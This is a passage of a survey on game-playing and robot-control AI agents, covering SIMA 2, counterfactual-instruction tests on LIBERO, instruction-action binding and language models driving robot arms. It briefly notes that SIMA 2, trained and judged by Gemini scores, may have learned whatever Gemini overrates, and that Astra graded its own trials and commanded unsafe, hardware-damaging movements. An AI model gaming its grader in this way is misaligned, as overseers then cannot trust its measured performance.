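After this imitation stage, SIMA 2 went through reinforcement learning. Each task combined a saved game state, an instruction, and a small program, called a verification function, that decided whether the agent had succeeded. A task might start in a forest, with the instruction "gather wood" and a function that checks for the on-screen message announcing new wood. The agent received a reward if the function confirmed success. Other tasks rewarded correct answers to questions about the scene, and some gave extra rewards for following instructions closely.

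The team collected many tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to suggest things to do nearby. To get more, the team ran the verification functions over the recordings of human play. When a function detected that a player had achieved something, the team paired the achievement with a nearby game state to make a new task. This is a variation on hindsight relabelling. The recording shows that the task is possible, but the agent doesn't have to copy how the player did it. The team then dropped tasks that a person couldn't complete in the time allowed.

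This stage comes closer to the goal account than anything in SIMA's training, because the reward depends on the result. The paper gives no game scores from before the reward stage, so readers cannot tell how much of SIMA 2's success comes from reward and how much from imitation.

The verification functions also limit which goals can be rewarded. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so most of the functions depend on text or colours on the screen. They can confirm that a player has picked up wood, but not that a player has followed the instruction "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", because the game shows no message when that is done.

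### Success in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 succeeded on 65% of tasks in the games it trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), notes that SIMA's figure comes from a new and much harder set of tests. Some tasks now required the agent to keep still after finishing, to show that it had recognised the task was complete. Stopping is relevant to whether the agent pursues goals, but SIMA 2's training data included examples of doing nothing after success, so the agent could have learned to stop by imitation.

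The people in this comparison knew the games well. Bolton and colleagues tested them with and without the agents' time limits, and they did better without. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players lost time to inattention and slow connections. SiliconANGLE doesn't specify which condition produced the 71%. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at using machines and moving objects, and was weaker at gathering resources and fighting.

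The team kept two games out of training: ASKA, another Viking survival game, which first became available in June 2024, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, they tested the agents on 50 types of task from an existing benchmark, each in 15 different worlds. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. A type presumably counts as completed if the agent managed it at least once, so SIMA 2's success rate across all attempts could be lower than 26 in 50.

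The web is full of Minecraft guides, so Gemini's training data included a good deal about what the game looks like and what its terms mean. Minecraft therefore tests whether the agent can turn that knowledge into key presses. ASKA is too recent for the training data to have included as much about it. In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire some distance away and identify the right buttons in menus it had never encountered.

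For comparison, the team recruited people who had experience with video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions about the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded on about 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and about 32% of a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. Only first attempts could count, because a person learns how a game works within two or three tasks.

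Bolton and colleagues caution against reading too much into direct comparisons between SIMA 2 and people, because the two failed for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while the agents explored poorly. A person who knows where to go but is still learning the controls will improve quickly, yet their failure counts the same as that of an agent that wanders past the campfire.

### Gemini without game training

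The team also gave ordinary Gemini models the software-checked tests in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite, the base model for SIMA 2, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The team had worked hard on the prompts, partly to get the models to write actions in the right format.

These figures limit how much the prompt account can explain. Gemini could presumably produce instructions for chopping down a tree, but it couldn't find and press the right keys in time. It needed recordings of play for that, much as RT-2 needed robot recordings to move an arm. SIMA, by contrast, had learned the controls from players but had learned only the words in their annotations. Adding Gemini is probably a large part of why SIMA 2 did twice as well, though SIMA 2 also had more varied training data and the reward stage.

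The scores are from 2025, and they depend on the interface as well as the model. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a newer Gemini model one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had no special training in Minecraft. They controlled their characters by writing programs with an existing code library for Minecraft bots, so they didn't have to aim a mouse at moving images. They killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

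Each death was a large disturbance of a kind that small robot trials rarely include, and the agents kept returning to the same objective from new situations, as the goal account predicts. However, these agents relied on a language model that plans and writes code, so we can infer little from their behaviour about a policy that turns each screen image directly into key presses.

### Ripe tomatoes, emojis and sketches

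SIMA 2 also followed kinds of instruction that were missing from its game data. The paper and the announcement present these as demonstrations, whereas the test results above are measurements. The demonstrations show successful runs but don't include the number of attempts or a success rate.

| Instruction (all demonstrations) | What SIMA 2 did |
|---|---|
| "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" | Wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then walked there |
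| Requests in French, German and Mandarin Chinese | Carried them out, although all its game data was in English |
| Emojis of an axe and a tree | Chopped down a tree |
| A sketch of a tree, with a request to find such an object and interact with it appropriately | Found a tree and chopped it down |
| A question about what some egg-shaped objects were made of | Walked over, read the on-screen text and replied that they were plants containing carbon |

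Even a single success with the ripe tomato instruction is informative, because SIMA 2 had no game recording that connected tomatoes with houses. It could have reached the right house by luck if there were only a few in view, but its written reasoning makes that less likely. These demonstrations and the Minecraft results support the prompt account of how the agent works out what an instruction refers to.

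The agent's actions, walking to a house and chopping down a tree, are among the most common things people do in these games. As with RT-2, the model may have translated an unusual request into a familiar one.

In another demonstration, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". After that, "go right" made the character go left, and "jump" made it stay on the ground. SIMA 2 on its own mostly responds to the latest instruction, so the team added Gemini Pro, which reviewed the recent video every few steps and sent SIMA 2 new instructions in plain language. Gemini Pro could work out the reversal and pass on an ordinary command, so SIMA 2 didn't need to understand "the opposite". π0.7 and its high-level policy divide the work in a similar way.

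### Practising on tasks that Gemini proposes

Verification functions take work to write, and a new game has none. For games outside SIMA 2's training, Bolton and colleagues replaced both the human task writers and the functions with Gemini. One Gemini model looks at the current scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

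The scoring instructions reward completing the task and doing so without unnecessary actions. The team adjusted them on a small set of videos until the scores agreed with people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. Those judgements therefore still shaped the reward, although nobody had to demonstrate how to play the new game.

In ASKA, the team first used a fixed list of tasks, such as "gather the berries" and "extinguish the campfire". SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

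That comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because the agent had practised on these exact tasks and had trained to raise its scores from Gemini, which also judged the final performance. If Gemini tended to overrate a certain way of playing, the agent would have learned to play that way. People hadn't trained for Gemini's scores, and they could lose points for looking around before starting.

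A second experiment in ASKA avoids most of these problems. This time Gemini also proposed the tasks, concentrating on skills the agent lacked, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. Afterwards, a person instructed the agent step by step through the early stages of the game. It got much further than either SIMA or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so lenient scoring can't explain this result. The experiment shows that the agent had learned new skills, but not that it could plan its own progress, because the person still decided what to do next.

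The team also tried the method in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a description or picture into a realistic scene that a player can move through. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. Nearly all the tasks were navigation, and Gemini again judged the results.

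### Work since SIMA 2

Google DeepMind had not announced a SIMA 3 by August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the current agent. Moufarek and Bolton describe a new partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared universe. The research starts in an offline copy of the game, and its aims include long-term memory and planning over weeks or months. SIMA 2 is far from these aims, as its developers report that it remembers only a short stretch of play and struggles with long tasks that require it to check whether it has reached its goal. Its practice worlds have improved with *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more advanced physics.

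Other groups are working on training data and tests. *AceAction-5M* (2026) divides recordings of play into subtasks, each with a location to reach and a marked beginning and end, so that an agent can learn when to move on to the next one. *GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from Grand Theft Auto V into tasks for agents that play from screenshots. It checks the state of the game engine directly, so a task can count as complete even if no message appears on the screen.

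## Tests with changed instructions: obeying, ignoring, or repeating a familiar behaviour

SIMA's developers started their tests from positions that allowed many different tasks, so that an agent had to use the instruction. LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models, mostly does not require this. Policies often succeed on more than 90% of its tasks, and since 2025 several research groups have changed its instructions to test how much of that success depends on the words. They agree that fine-tuned policies often do the wrong task after such a change, but they disagree about why.

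### What a high LIBERO score measures

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot applies knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones. Work on vision-language-action models usually uses four groups of ten simulated tasks. In Spatial, the arm moves a black bowl that starts in different places. In Object, it puts one of several grocery items into a basket. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, and the Long tasks take more than one step.

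Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the instructions, objects and backgrounds stay the same, and only the starting positions change very slightly. Scores on the standard tests are now close to 100%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% for its own model and 98.6% for the best published one.

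Such scores are weak evidence of obedience, as a small example shows. Suppose the training data comes from two tables. At one table operators always moved a carrot to a plate, and at the other they always pushed a cup to the edge. For simplicity, treat each recording as a single choice of task. A policy that receives the instruction can give the operator's choice a probability of 1, which adds log 1 = 0 to the behaviour cloning objective, the highest possible value. A policy that never receives the instruction can do the same because it can identify the task from the table, so training does not favour either policy.

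Now suppose operators did two tasks at one table, moving the carrot in half of the recordings and the knife in the other half. Without the sentence, a policy can at best give each choice a probability of 0.5, so every recording adds log 0.5, or about −0.69. With the sentence, a policy can still reach 0, so training now favours using the words.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give the general rule:

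I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the scene o is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. At the two separate tables the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. At the shared table the right side is one bit.

Even at the shared table, a policy doesn't have to locate the objects named in its instructions. If the carrot is always on the left and the knife on the right, the policy may learn to reach left whenever the instruction says "carrot". It would also score a perfect 0 in training, but it would fail when someone swapped the objects.

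### Taking the instruction away

The simplest test is to remove the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language*, whose benchmark of counterfactual instructions is LIBERO-CF, removed it from policies that were already trained. With normal instructions, these policies scored between 85% and 99% on each group. Lian and colleagues instead trained a policy without any instructions.

| Success without an instruction (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
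|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, sentence removed after training | 83 | 98 | 10 | 85 |
| π0, sentence removed after training | 28 | 27 | 3 | 16 |
| π0.5, sentence removed after training | 68 | 57 | 10 | 72 |
| Lian and colleagues' policy, trained without sentences | 90 | 100 | 10 | 86 |

OpenVLA-OFT, the successor to OpenVLA, hardly needed the instruction on the Object tasks, and Lian and colleagues' policy did about as well on those tasks with or without instructions. The Goal tasks are the exception, where a guess at the intended task should be right about one time in ten.

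The last row is the best evidence about the benchmark, because it shows what a policy can achieve with no access to language. The other rows are harder to interpret. A policy that has always received a sentence may behave oddly when it gets an empty one, so π0's low scores don't prove that it was using the words well.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and found almost no change in performance on the Object tasks. They report a serious drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse on the Goal tasks in the table.

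The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 simulated household tasks from RoboCasa, Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions.

### Asking for a different task

These results show that policies can succeed without the words. Researchers also tested what happens when the words conflict with a familiar scene's usual task. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view. Success on such requests fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

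Fei and colleagues first noticed something odd when rewording instructions lowered success less than most other changes did. Recent models still do well on that part of the benchmark, with 91.2% for *ΔWAM* and 83.9% for the model in *RoboSeed* (2026), but a policy that ignored the instruction could also pass it.

*When Vision Overrides Language* measured separately how often robot models followed the instruction and how often they repeated the scene's usual task. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of attempts and the usual task's object in 66%. It completed the requested task in 13% of attempts and the usual one in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 5% of attempts.

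When the researchers removed the usual object from the scene, π0.5's success rate on the same spatial requests rose from 24% to 54%. Part of that gain may be luck, since the arm had one fewer object to grasp by mistake. But the arm could evidently do more of these tasks than it had done with the usual object present.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, varied one part of the instruction at a time. On the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time. On 59 new tasks in the same scenes, it succeeded 21.4% of the time:

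| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| Where to put it | 13 | 0.0 |
| Which of several similar objects, described by position | 5 | 11.0 |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

π0.5 never once put an object in a new place in 260 attempts. Its success with new objects varied from 0% to 80% depending on the task, and Hou and Zhao suspect that it succeeded where the new request happened to resemble a trained one. They conclude that such models largely ignore language. However, they report success rates rather than where the arm went, and a policy that reacts to the new words in the wrong way also scores zero.

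### A flaw in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues introduced LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes objects, positions, wording and tasks. They reported that scores above 90% could fall to 0% under these changes. They also described a policy that made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with "xxx", and one that closed its gripper on empty air after they removed the target object.

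Chen and colleagues found an error in the code that Zhou and colleagues released. LIBERO-PRO writes each new instruction into a task file, but the program that runs the test read the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old wording. So the policy received the original instruction, but the simulator checked whether it had completed the new task. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

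Results produced with this code can't show whether the robot obeys instructions on new tasks, because a perfectly obedient robot would also have failed. They also can't show how it responds to rewording, because the policy never received the reworded sentence. If the nonsense instructions went through the same code, the robot's movements stayed the same because the policy never received those instructions either. The tests with moved objects are still valid, because their instructions weren't supposed to change.

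Even with the instructions delivered correctly, π0.5 succeeded on only 53% of new tasks in the Spatial group, 21% in Goal, 17% in Long and 11% in Object, compared with 92–99% on the original tasks. A scripted program given the same instructions and the true object positions completed 90 of 100 new tasks in the Object group, so the tasks were feasible.

The error affects only LIBERO-PRO. In LIBERO-CF and LangGap, π0.5 completed some of the new tasks, which would have been very unlikely if it had received the old instructions.

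### Instruction-action binding

Chen and colleagues attribute many of these failures to what they call instruction-action binding, and argue that "ignoring language" is the wrong diagnosis. The instruction selects a familiar behaviour, and the policy doesn't combine the instruction with the scene to work out the right one. In the extreme case, which they call lookup, the scene plays no part in the choice. Lookup is the purest form of the selector account, but Chen and colleagues treat it as a simplification because a real policy still uses the camera to adjust its movements.

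If every recording of "put the knife on the plate" shows much the same movement, a lookup policy fits the data as well as a grounded one that finds the knife in the current scene. The two policies behave differently when the right action changes, so the team recorded what π0.5, fine-tuned on all four LIBERO groups, did in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. In the Object trials, the team moved the objects but kept the instruction the same. Nearly all the other trials changed the instruction.

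| What π0.5 did | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 55 | 34 | 55 | 56 | 200 |
| Another trained task | 7 | 6 | 44 | 2 | 59 |
| Mixture of familiar parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Followed the change, at least roughly | 51 | 28 | 15 | 7 | 101 |
| No coherent movement | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Trials | 120 | 69 | 120 | 72 | 381 |

In 69% of the trials, the arm repeated a familiar behaviour instead of doing what the change required. It followed the change in 27% and made no coherent movement in 4%. The familiar share is 87% if we exclude the two kinds of change under which the old behaviour could still be right, such as moving the target by 10 centimetres. A person had to judge what each movement resembled, but a second person labelled 117 of the trials and agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them. Results were similar for Nvidia's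 GR00T-N1.7, which repeated a familiar behaviour in 73% of trials, followed the change in 14% and made no coherent movement in 13%.

Only part of the 69% figure is evidence for binding. A Spatial or Long scene already reveals the original task, so an arm that carries on with that task may be ignoring the sentence.

The Goal trials are more informative because their ten tasks share a scene that doesn't indicate which one to do. A policy that ignored the instruction would therefore do the original task only about one time in ten. π0.5 did it in 55 of 120 trials, so the unchanged parts of the instruction must have led it to that task. In another 44 trials, it did a different task that it had been trained on. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, this happened in 21 of 30 trials.

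In the Object trials, vision guided the arm's grasp but didn't correct its choice of which object to pick up. When the target moved by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When the target swapped places with another object, the arm usually went to the old place and picked up whatever was there. In nine trials, the team swapped the objects and then shifted the wrong one by 10 centimetres. The arm tracked the wrong object to its new position every time.

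### Moving the arm by changing its internal state

If the instruction selects a trained task, the network's internal state may show which one. In π0.5, the tokens that become actions get their information about the images and sentence from stored lists of numbers called keys and values. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal trials in which the arm had done the wrong trained task. They compared the keys and values from each changed instruction with those from all ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the arm had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

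A match like this could be a by-product with no effect on the arm. To test this, the team replaced the stored numbers at every step of one Object task with numbers computed from another task's instruction and opening camera images. The real scene and instruction stayed the same. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs. In 200 control runs with the original numbers, it never did, and it completed the original task every time.

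With the swapped numbers, the arm completed neither task in any run. It was in effect working from a frozen picture of another scene, so it had no fresh images to guide a grasp. The swapped numbers also contained the other task's images as well as its instruction, which limits what the experiment proves about words. The swap redirected the arm in all four runs for 25 of the 50 pairs of tasks, and in none for 21 pairs.

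A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the words. The team kept the camera images fixed, replaced the numbers representing the instruction with those for a different one, and compared the change in predicted movement with recordings of each task. The change resembled the newly named task more than the others, with an average similarity of 0.44 to the new task and 0.18 to the rest. On recorded images from a real arm, swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while swapping only the images did so in about one fifth. The words strongly influence these policies, even when the arm does the wrong thing.

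### Colour words and familiar places

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making test in which a robot arm had to pick one of two objects, named by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The policies had encountered all the objects and places in training, but the test combined instructions and layouts in new ways.

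| Correct object grasped (%) | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6's scores for "red" and "blue" add up to 10%. A policy that ignored the colour word and always grasped one of the objects would have scores adding up to about 100%, so the word did affect the arm, but the arm went to the wrong object almost every time. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down after the red object had moved to the top. Being-H0.5 often took the upper object whatever the instruction was. π0.5 scored close to chance and often stalled.

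In work from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that different models take different shortcuts. They kept LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged but gave the arm a training instruction for another object in view. They chose cases where that object was in a different position from the one in its own demonstrations, so they could tell whether the arm went to the named object, to that object's position in the demonstrations, or to the scene's original target.

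| Where the gripper first closed | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Hardly any attempt ended at the requested object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the vision shortcut. The three π models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training, which Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut. "Ignores language" therefore fairly describes only some of these policies.

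This also makes the LIBERO-CF results harder to interpret. The Object tasks place their targets in only two positions, so the scene's usual target is often where the requested object used to be. An arm that goes there appears to have ignored the instruction, even if it went there because of the instruction.

π0.5 might have lost the ability to find objects by name, or it might have the ability and not use it. Zhang and colleagues first measured attention, the weight that the tokens for an object's name give to each part of the image. In π0.5, this weight followed an object to its new position, where it averaged 6.4 times the level for the whole image. In π0 it didn't follow. They then blocked one route at a time from the instruction to the action, in scenes where the target had swapped places with another object:

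- **No block:** the gripper closed on the moved target in 29 of 200 trials.
- **Route through the image blocked:** it closed on the moved target in none. Image tokens could no longer take in the words, so nothing marked the named object in the picture.
- **Direct route from words to action blocked:** it closed on the moved target in 64 trials, and completed tasks rose from 15 to 81.

So π0.5 was using its ability to find the named object, but the direct link between the words and a familiar place often overrode it. With everything in its usual position, the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials even without that link. Ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict because the ability and the link both lead the arm to the same place.

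### Remedies

Chen and colleagues tried to make lookup fail during training. For each demonstration, they added another with the same instruction in a rearranged scene that calls for a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted the scene, transformed the arm's path to match, and kept only the replays that completed the task. They then trained on each pair together:

loss = L(o, ℓ, a) + L(o′, ℓ, a′)

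L is the usual imitation loss, o′ is the rearranged scene, and a′ is the movement that scene requires. A policy that uses only the instruction can't choose correctly between a and a′.

The rearrangement also has to be visible in the image. In an early attempt on the Object tasks, the team mirrored scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy could no longer identify the right movement.

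The clearest result comes from a real robot arm that had to put a named object in a box. Every version of its policy learned from 400 demonstrations. When all 400 came from one arrangement of the table, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the demonstrations covered four arrangements, and in 35 when it trained on matched pairs. Most of the gain came from varying the arrangement. The trials moved the objects but kept the instruction the same, so they test whether the arm finds what the words refer to, but not whether it obeys a new request.

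Retraining helped less with new tasks than with swapped positions. On LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from 21% to 28% with new tasks, compared with 36% to 59% with swapped positions. The results depended closely on what varied in the training data. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial group, the original policy still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 trials, and the retrained one did so in 3. Both policies kept picking up the bowl when the instruction named a new object. Every Spatial instruction in the training data mentions the same black bowl, so neither policy needed the object's name to complete the training tasks.

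Demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene address this gap more directly. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on one such task and raised its success from about 4% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. With five new tasks and one original one, success on the new tasks reached 28%. With 16 new tasks and no original ones, it fell from 26% to 6%, and adding the original tasks only restored it to 28%. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, so full training might do better. Even so, a few extra tasks per scene evidently don't guarantee that a policy learns to use the words in general.

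*CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels to the training data, pairing the same camera image with other instructions and actions that fit them. An arm trained without these labels often wavered between putting an object in a pot and putting it on a cloth when both were possible. Adding the labels doubled success when distracting objects were present.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. The new objective rewarded the network when its internal representation of the action made the instruction easier to predict than it was from the scene alone. Average success on four simulated tasks in unfamiliar-looking scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

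Other methods leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its output while the robot runs. π0.7 uses guidance for its speed and quality labels, and *When Vision Overrides Language* applied the same kind of guidance to the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the route through the image and removed the effect of the direct route.

| Run-time method, applied to π0.5 | Test | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
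|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-instruction guidance, *When Vision Overrides Language* | New requests, LIBERO-CF | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| The same, with a separately trained vision-only policy for comparison | New requests, LIBERO-CF | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Separate routes, Zhang and colleagues | Swapped positions, LIBERO-PRO Object | 16.6 | 40.8 |
| Separate routes, Zhang and colleagues | New requests, LIBERO-PRO | 29.6 | 34.3 |

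Whole-instruction guidance amplifies the instruction's effect, which was small in OpenVLA-OFT. Without the separate vision-only policy, guidance raised that model's success on LIBERO-CF only from 0.4% to 0.9%. Guidance can also amplify an instruction's misleading effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a moved can of alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the incorrect reaches ended where the can had been. It also lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, while separating the routes lowered it only to 95.2%.

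Separating the routes helps only if the policy can already find the object by name. It raised correct reaches for a moved milk carton from 0 to 46 out of 50, but didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 hardly connected to the right part of the image.

### Narrow fine-tuning or the method itself?

Almost all of these failures come from policies fine-tuned on a small set of tasks. Broader training gives better results. OpenVLA could usually pick either of two objects on request after training on scenes with many tasks, and π0.7 did much better than its predecessors at reversed tasks. In Lian and colleagues' experiment with recordings from BridgeData V2 and RT-1, a policy trained without instructions ended with an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with them. The first error is about 60% higher, so the instructions in that varied data carried useful information, although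 they call the two errors comparable.

Fine-tuning is not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues examined the base versions of the π models, before any training on LIBERO. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention from an object's name no longer followed the object when it moved, though it had in the vision-language model from which both were built. Broad robot training had weakened this link in these two models but preserved it in π0.5. The instructions in robot data may also be less varied than the amount of data suggests. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of training datasets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were unique.

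Reinforcement learning can leave the same weakness as imitation. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 further with reinforcement learning, rewarding success on the original instructions and scenes. Its scores on swapped positions and new tasks stayed within four points of their previous values. Using four times as many of the original demonstrations didn't close the gap either. Both methods score a policy only on the pairs of instructions and scenes in training, so neither penalises a shortcut that works on all of them.

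The problem therefore seems to come from the training objective and narrow data together. The objective allows a policy to treat instructions as labels, and narrow data does not train it to do otherwise. It is less clear how varied the data would need to be. Chen and colleagues tested their policies only after fine-tuning them on specific tasks, and they note that they haven't tried a generalist policy without that step.

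## General language models that control a robot directly from a prompt

The policies that failed on LIBERO's changed instructions had learned to connect a scene or a sentence with one familiar movement. A general language model that has not been fine-tuned on robot recordings should have few such habits, and its instruction is a prompt. It is therefore a good comparison for the trained policies, provided it can control a robot. In SIMA 2's 2025 tests, Gemini models without fine-tuning could barely control a game character, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a good painting by the fifth attempt.

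### What Astra receives and what it outputs

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each attempt starts with a prompt that describes the robot, gives the instruction and explains how the benchmark scores the task. At every turn, Astra receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the position and angle of both grippers. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images.

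Astra outputs a set of target numbers. For "put the knife on the plate", its first output might send the right gripper to x = 0.12, y = −0.30 and z = 0.85 metres (invented numbers), open and pointing straight down, with a note that the knife lies to the right of the plate. Ordinary software works out the joint angles, moves the arm and reports how far from the target the gripper stopped. Astra then receives new images and chooses the next target, up to 100 times per attempt. Simulated time passes only while the arm moves. The text of all earlier turns stays in the prompt, so Astra, unlike most trained policies, has a record of what it has tried.

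### Better at meaning than at contact

In 2,100 trials, 50 per task, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 trained policies then on the public leaderboard. The best of those policies, DM0.5, had quite different strengths from Astra's.

| Success (%) | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
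| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

The comparison is uneven because the trained policies didn't get the explanatory text. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboICL* that these policies also had no demonstrations of the open-ended tasks to train on. But a robot has to rely on the words in those tasks, and Astra's lead on them is very large.

In a mahjong task, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task. The best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. In one attempt at building a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. By contrast, π0.5 moved competently on LIBERO, but to the wrong object.

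Zhang and colleagues also retested Astra on eight pick-up scenes it had already solved, with one attempt per scene under each disturbance. It succeeded in three when they made every movement land about 10 centimetres off target, and in four when they reversed the coordinate axes. In one of those four, it wrote that its sense of forward and back had been the wrong way round. The goal account predicts such recovery from unfamiliar situations, although some of the successes may just reflect repeated tries.

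None of this holds for language models in general. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of 2,100 trials with the same interface. *VIA* (2026) also reports that success depended on the model. The system's success rate rose from 38% to 73% and then 100% with successively stronger OpenAI models.

### On real arms

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% success on real robots without demonstrations. Astra was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed every attempt at some tasks that were more constrained.

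Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They ran nine general models on a real two-arm robot, with 120 trials for each model and setting and at most 40 movements per trial. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores measure progress through a task, and the models rarely finished one. Astra graded the videos, including those of its own trials, and progress counted even if the robot later undid it.

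Most models could identify the next step and how to recover from a failed action, but ran out of movements. One task was to stack bowls so wide that the gripper could only hold them by their thin rims. The gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it was holding a rim or nothing. The five stronger models checked their grip by lifting, and each completed the task in at least 70% of its trials. Weaker models often let go of a bowl they were holding.

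### Prepared movements and written code

In these experiments, Astra could send the gripper anywhere within reach. Engineers can instead give a model a list of prepared movements to choose from. Google's SayCan did this in 2022. Its language model could plan the steps for cleaning up a spill but needed other software to carry out each one.

*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller commands, such as moving the left gripper a chosen distance along one axis, turning it or closing it. With these commands, Astra succeeded in 53.2% of 500 simulated trials across 50 tasks, compared with 46.0% for π0.5, which had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. On RoboDojo, Astra reached 35.7% with the commands, well above its result with free targets, but the system also differed in other ways. For example, it drew a grid on the camera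 images, and removing the grid lowered another model's success from 47.0% to 32.4%.

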